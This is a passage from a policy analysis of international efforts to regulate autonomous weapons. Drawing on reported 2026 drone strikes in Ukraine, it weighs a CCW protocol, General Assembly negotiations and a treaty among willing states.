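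## Whether these methods can work for autonomous weapons

There are three main reasons to doubt that small states can repeat their earlier successes. The earlier treaties dealt with objects that an inspector could identify in a depot, but autonomy is a behavior that the same drone may show on one flight and not on the next. Armies also value autonomy far more than they valued blinding lasers, and campaigners have had few victims to show. A few years ago these doubts were largely predictions, but the war in Ukraine now provides some evidence.

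| Weapon | What the rule had to describe | Military value at the time | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Lasers designed to blind people | Low | Hardly any battlefield cases, but a familiar and feared injury |
| Anti-personnel mines | Mines that a person sets off | Disputed, though many armies used them | Thousands of casualties a year |
| Cluster munitions | Weapons that scatter small bombs | Considerable for armies that owned them | Deaths from unexploded bombs, notably in Lebanon |
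| Autonomous weapons | A function that many weapons can have | High and rising | A few reported cases since 2024 |

### Autonomy as a function

A small computer and some software can make an existing drone autonomous. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya attack drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The drone's operators had directed it towards a particular area, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Investigators found an Nvidia computer module and object-recognition software in the wreckage (Katola, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, 2026). Nvidia does not sell the module in Russia, but buyers can get it on resale markets (Ruberry, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, 2026).

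A reported Ukrainian case shows even more clearly that autonomy can be a setting that operators turn on. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian forces tested drones near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. The drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight after operators switched them to "Terminator mode".

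So it would be hard to ban a category of weapon the way the mine treaty did. An alternative is to regulate the user by requiring people to keep control over the use of force, whatever the weapon. Sauer takes this approach in *Stepping back from the brink* and considers regulation "difficult, yet imperative and feasible". The GGE's text of September 2026 does the same. Its definition depends on what a system can do, so a drone with an autonomous mode would probably meet it even when a person is steering.

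Checking compliance is harder, because a witness on the ground cannot tell whether anyone was steering a drone. Investigators can sometimes find out from the wreckage. In Zaporizhzhia, they could read the recognition software because nobody had encrypted it. Bondar (2026), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites Ukrainian analysis of another Russian drone, the V2U, which lacked the communication parts an operator would need to control it. But an army can encrypt its software, and if a drone carries both a radio link and recognition software, the wreckage proves only that it could have attacked by itself.

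### Military value

Jamming is the main reason armies at the front want autonomy. An ordinary attack drone depends on a radio link to its operator, which the enemy tries to jam before the drone arrives. A drone that can recognise its target keeps flying if the link is lost. Charter 97's *NYT*, a summary of New York Times reporting from January 2026, describes Ukrainian units using drones that resist jamming and complete the last stage of an attack without an operator.

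The laser ban faced no comparable obstacle, since the Pentagon had found little use for weapons that blind people. The war has strengthened doubts about whether these methods can work for autonomous weapons. Bondar concludes that Russia has kept developing and deploying its autonomous drone despite civilian casualties.

However, a drone can sometimes resist jamming without choosing its own target. If an operator picks out a tank and the software only follows it for the last kilometre, a person has selected the target. A drone limited to this probably falls outside the GGE's definition, so a treaty could restrict drones that search for their own targets and leave armies much of what they now value. This distinction may not last, because as jamming reaches further from the target, software has to take over earlier and eventually has to choose the target too.

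### Victims

Campaigners can now point to specific victims. Press accounts of the Zaporizhzhia strike, including Meduza's *NYT* (2026), give the ages of the three people killed, and The Insider names one. Ruberry reports that experts believe these were the first people Russia had killed with no human in the loop. That may be wrong, because Bondar had already linked the V2U to civilian casualties in April.

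Three deaths are still very few compared with the toll from landmines. The injuries also look like those from any other drone. A person who lost a leg to a mine did not need an expert to identify the weapon, but in Zaporizhzhia specialists had to examine the wreckage, and seven weeks passed before the story became public.

Even clear cases of harm from autonomous weapons can support opposite conclusions. El País's *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) notes that the ICRC strongly opposes AI weapons that operate without people, while some experts argue that such weapons are safer. A government can respond to a strike that kills civilians by promising better software, whereas mine makers could add a timer but could not make a mine tell a child from a soldier.

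The moral objection to letting a machine decide to kill someone does not depend on casualty figures, and it may already have public support. Løvold cites an October 2026 survey from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty to control AI weapons, in which 94 per cent of British respondents favoured one. They might answer differently if their own country faced an invasion. Russia had not softened its position by the Review Conference, four months after the deaths in Zaporizhzhia.

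### Who can keep up with the talks

Many governments support a treaty, but far fewer regularly take part in the discussions. Automated Decision Research recorded 49 countries speaking at the GGE's March 2026 session, for themselves or for a group. Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil each spoke ten times or more, and another 21 countries spoke at least five times. Thirteen of these 26 countries support a treaty, compared with about two-thirds of all states. Eight do not support one, and five have not declared a position.

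The balance was worse for them in September, when delegations were deciding which paragraphs to delete. By the last morning, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten times or more, and none of the three was pressing for a treaty.

States need staff to speak often in the GGE. There seem to be no published figures comparing the size of delegations or who pays for their travel, so it is hard to measure how much money matters, but the timetable gives some idea of the burden. The plan that seven treaty supporters put forward for 2027 would have required 25 days of meetings in Geneva. A large power can fly in lawyers, engineers and officers for these meetings, but a mission with three diplomats who also cover health, trade and human rights has to miss some of them. Late-night bargaining makes this worse. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold,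 2026) recounts that at the Review Conference a new draft mandate appeared at about two in the morning and no longer had its main verb by half past three. A delegate who had gone home, or who needed fresh instructions from the capital, could do little about it.

Outside organisations make up for part of the gap. The ICRC supplies legal analysis and proposed wording. Campaigners brief diplomats, organise expert panels and track what each government has said. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots sent governments a short paper on the year's remaining meetings and what to ask for at each. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, offers campaigners advice on messages, partnerships and tactics.

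The political scientist Ingvild Bode found in 2019 that governments, especially those from the global South, routinely acknowledged the campaign's influence on the Geneva talks. A small delegation that relies on campaigners for expertise might also adopt their priorities, but the treaty supporters evidently make their own decisions. In November 2026 they accepted a mandate that the campaign had urged them to reject.

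States from the global South also have more partners now. In early 2020 only 30 CCW parties, most of them from the global South, were calling for treaty negotiations, and Austria was the only EU member among them. The seven states that led the push in 2026 were three from Latin America, three from the EU, and New Zealand. This group is much closer to the coalitions that produced the bans on mines and cluster munitions.

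Counting speeches leaves much of this out. A statement by the African Group counts once, though the group speaks for many governments. A state that says nothing may agree with the previous speaker, may have settled the matter with the chair beforehand, or may have nobody in the room. Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate" was probably the most effective intervention of November 2026.

### A protocol within the CCW

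Supporters of a treaty have three main routes. They can keep working towards a CCW protocol, ask the General Assembly to open negotiations, or write a treaty among willing states.

| | CCW protocol | General Assembly treaty | Treaty among willing states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supports it | The seven states of 2026; Switzerland | Some campaigners, including the Future of Life Institute | Some campaigners, as one option |
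| What it needs | No objection from any party | A sponsor, a majority and rules that allow voting | A host, a core group and a deadline |
| Who would probably stay out | Few at adoption, though some might not ratify | Russia, the United States, Israel and some allies | The same states, and perhaps more American allies |
| Likely effect on non-parties | Strongest, but for weaker rules | Some pressure, mostly on reputation | Stigma, and pressure through allies that join |

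Løvold reports that a clear majority at the CCW in November initially backed the committee chair's proposal for a protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states wanted one within a year. Russia then objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind.

A protocol would therefore require Russia, and probably the United States, to change policy. It might also add little new law, since one version of the mandate would have had it mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". Other states would find it hard to dismiss a protocol that the main military powers accepted, but a government that does not block a text is not obliged to ratify it.

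There is also a way to start negotiations in the CCW without consensus. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to Article 8 of the convention, which works as follows:

1. A state or group of states sends the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol.
2. The Secretary-General asks all the parties for their views.
3. If a majority agrees, which now means at least 65 of the 128, he convenes a negotiating conference open to every state, including those outside the CCW.

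Seventy parties had backed negotiations on the GGE's text by September 2026, so there may already be enough votes to start them under Article 8, though some of these governments might not want to force the issue. Even if negotiations began, they might not end in agreement, because CCW parties have adopted all their protocols by consensus and the objectors would surely insist that this conference do the same.

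### Negotiations in the General Assembly

A General Assembly process would include the third of UN members that do not belong to the CCW. It would also begin with support from a large majority of states. The First Committee's resolution of October 2026 called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it, and nine states abstained.

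However, the 163 states in favour voted for negotiations in the CCW, and nobody knows how many would support moving them to New York. Canada, Japan and others have said they prefer Geneva. The First Committee's next regular session is not until autumn 2027, when the GGE will be halfway through its new mandate.

The sponsors would also have to choose how the conference makes decisions. Under a consensus rule, the states developing autonomous weapons could weaken the text, as the large exporters did with the arms trade treaty. If a two-thirds majority could decide, as in the nuclear ban negotiations, these states could stay away. The treaty would then probably affect them mainly by making the weapons politically harder to use, and the nuclear ban has so far shown little effect of this kind.

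### A treaty among willing states

Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), published with the Harvard clinic, argued for moving negotiations from the CCW to the General Assembly or an independent process. In a statement to CCW parties a few days later, Human Rights Watch (2022) listed four features that help such processes produce strong treaties quickly: a common purpose, decisions by vote, clear deadlines and a commitment to inclusivity. An independent process can have the first three from the start. Inclusivity partly conflicts with common purpose. The cluster munition talks, for example, kept a common purpose by allowing only states that endorsed the aim to participate fully.

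This route needs a government to take the lead, as Canada did for mines and Norway for cluster munitions. None seems to have offered yet. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen for *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) that such a process depends on whether the CCW produces meaningful results in 2027 and 2028 and, if it does not, whether the pro-treaty majority is willing to act.

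Human Rights Watch expects a treaty to restrain even states outside it by stigmatising the removal of human control. American restraint on landmines gives that some support. But stigma works best when people can see who has broken the rule, which is hard with autonomous weapons. Pressure through allies may be weaker too, since several American allies resist binding rules themselves. Export controls among members would face the same problem as with the Nvidia module, which reached Russia without an official seller.

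The spread of cheap components is also the best argument for a treaty without Russia or the United States. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous drones are within reach of dozens of countries, which need only add a small computer to drones they already have. A treaty that kept a hundred countries from building or buying autonomous weapons could achieve a good deal even if neither power joined.

### The case for leaving now

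World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* points out that the mine and cluster munition campaigns each left the CCW after one failed attempt. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have now been through three Review Conferences, in 2016, 2021 and 2026, and any party can block a binding result again in 2028. If Russia and the United States will stay outside binding rules regardless, two more years of CCW talks with them may gain nothing.

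Several people drew this conclusion as soon as the conference ended. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, called the outcome "an empty agreement" in the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) and urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people would now have to pursue rules elsewhere.

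Minor (2024), in *Remarks to Vienna conference on autonomous weapons and the challenge of regulation*, warned that if governments did not agree on rules, states would set them by using the weapons. She wanted a forum where "a highly militarised minority" could not block progress. Her warning has more force after the strike in Zaporizhzhia. Once several armies have bought autonomous drones and trained soldiers to rely on them, even governments that support a treaty today will be harder to persuade.

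### The case for staying until 2028

Switzerland and others who defend the November decision can answer that the main military powers have, for the first time, agreed to help write an instrument. If the treaty supporters walked out now, those powers could drop the text they accepted in September and blame the supporters. In November the supporters also accepted two more years of work under the new mandate, and they would have trouble explaining to undecided states why they had given up by January.

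This is also a bad time to recruit states to a treaty. Governments on Russia's border are rearming, and Ukraine depends heavily on drones. To join a treaty opened for signature in 2027, they would have to renounce a weapon they think they may need, and their refusal could discourage others. By 2028 the war may have ended, or the GGE may have shown that it cannot reach an agreement, and either would make it easier to persuade hesitant states to join.

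The argument for staying in the CCW seems somewhat stronger for the next two years, mainly because no host has come forward and support for moving the talks is untested. While the GGE is meeting, treaty supporters could still draft a full treaty text, look for a host and ask the 70 CCW parties whether they would back an Article 8 proposal. Norway and its partners could reject a weak CCW protocol in 2011 because they already had a treaty of their own. Even a credible plan for such a treaty would give supporters more to bargain with in 2028 than they had in 2026.

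So far their warnings have not been very convincing. In October 2026 Belgium told the First Committee that failure to adopt a treaty mandate "would significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW. A month later it softened its position to secure a decision without that mandate.
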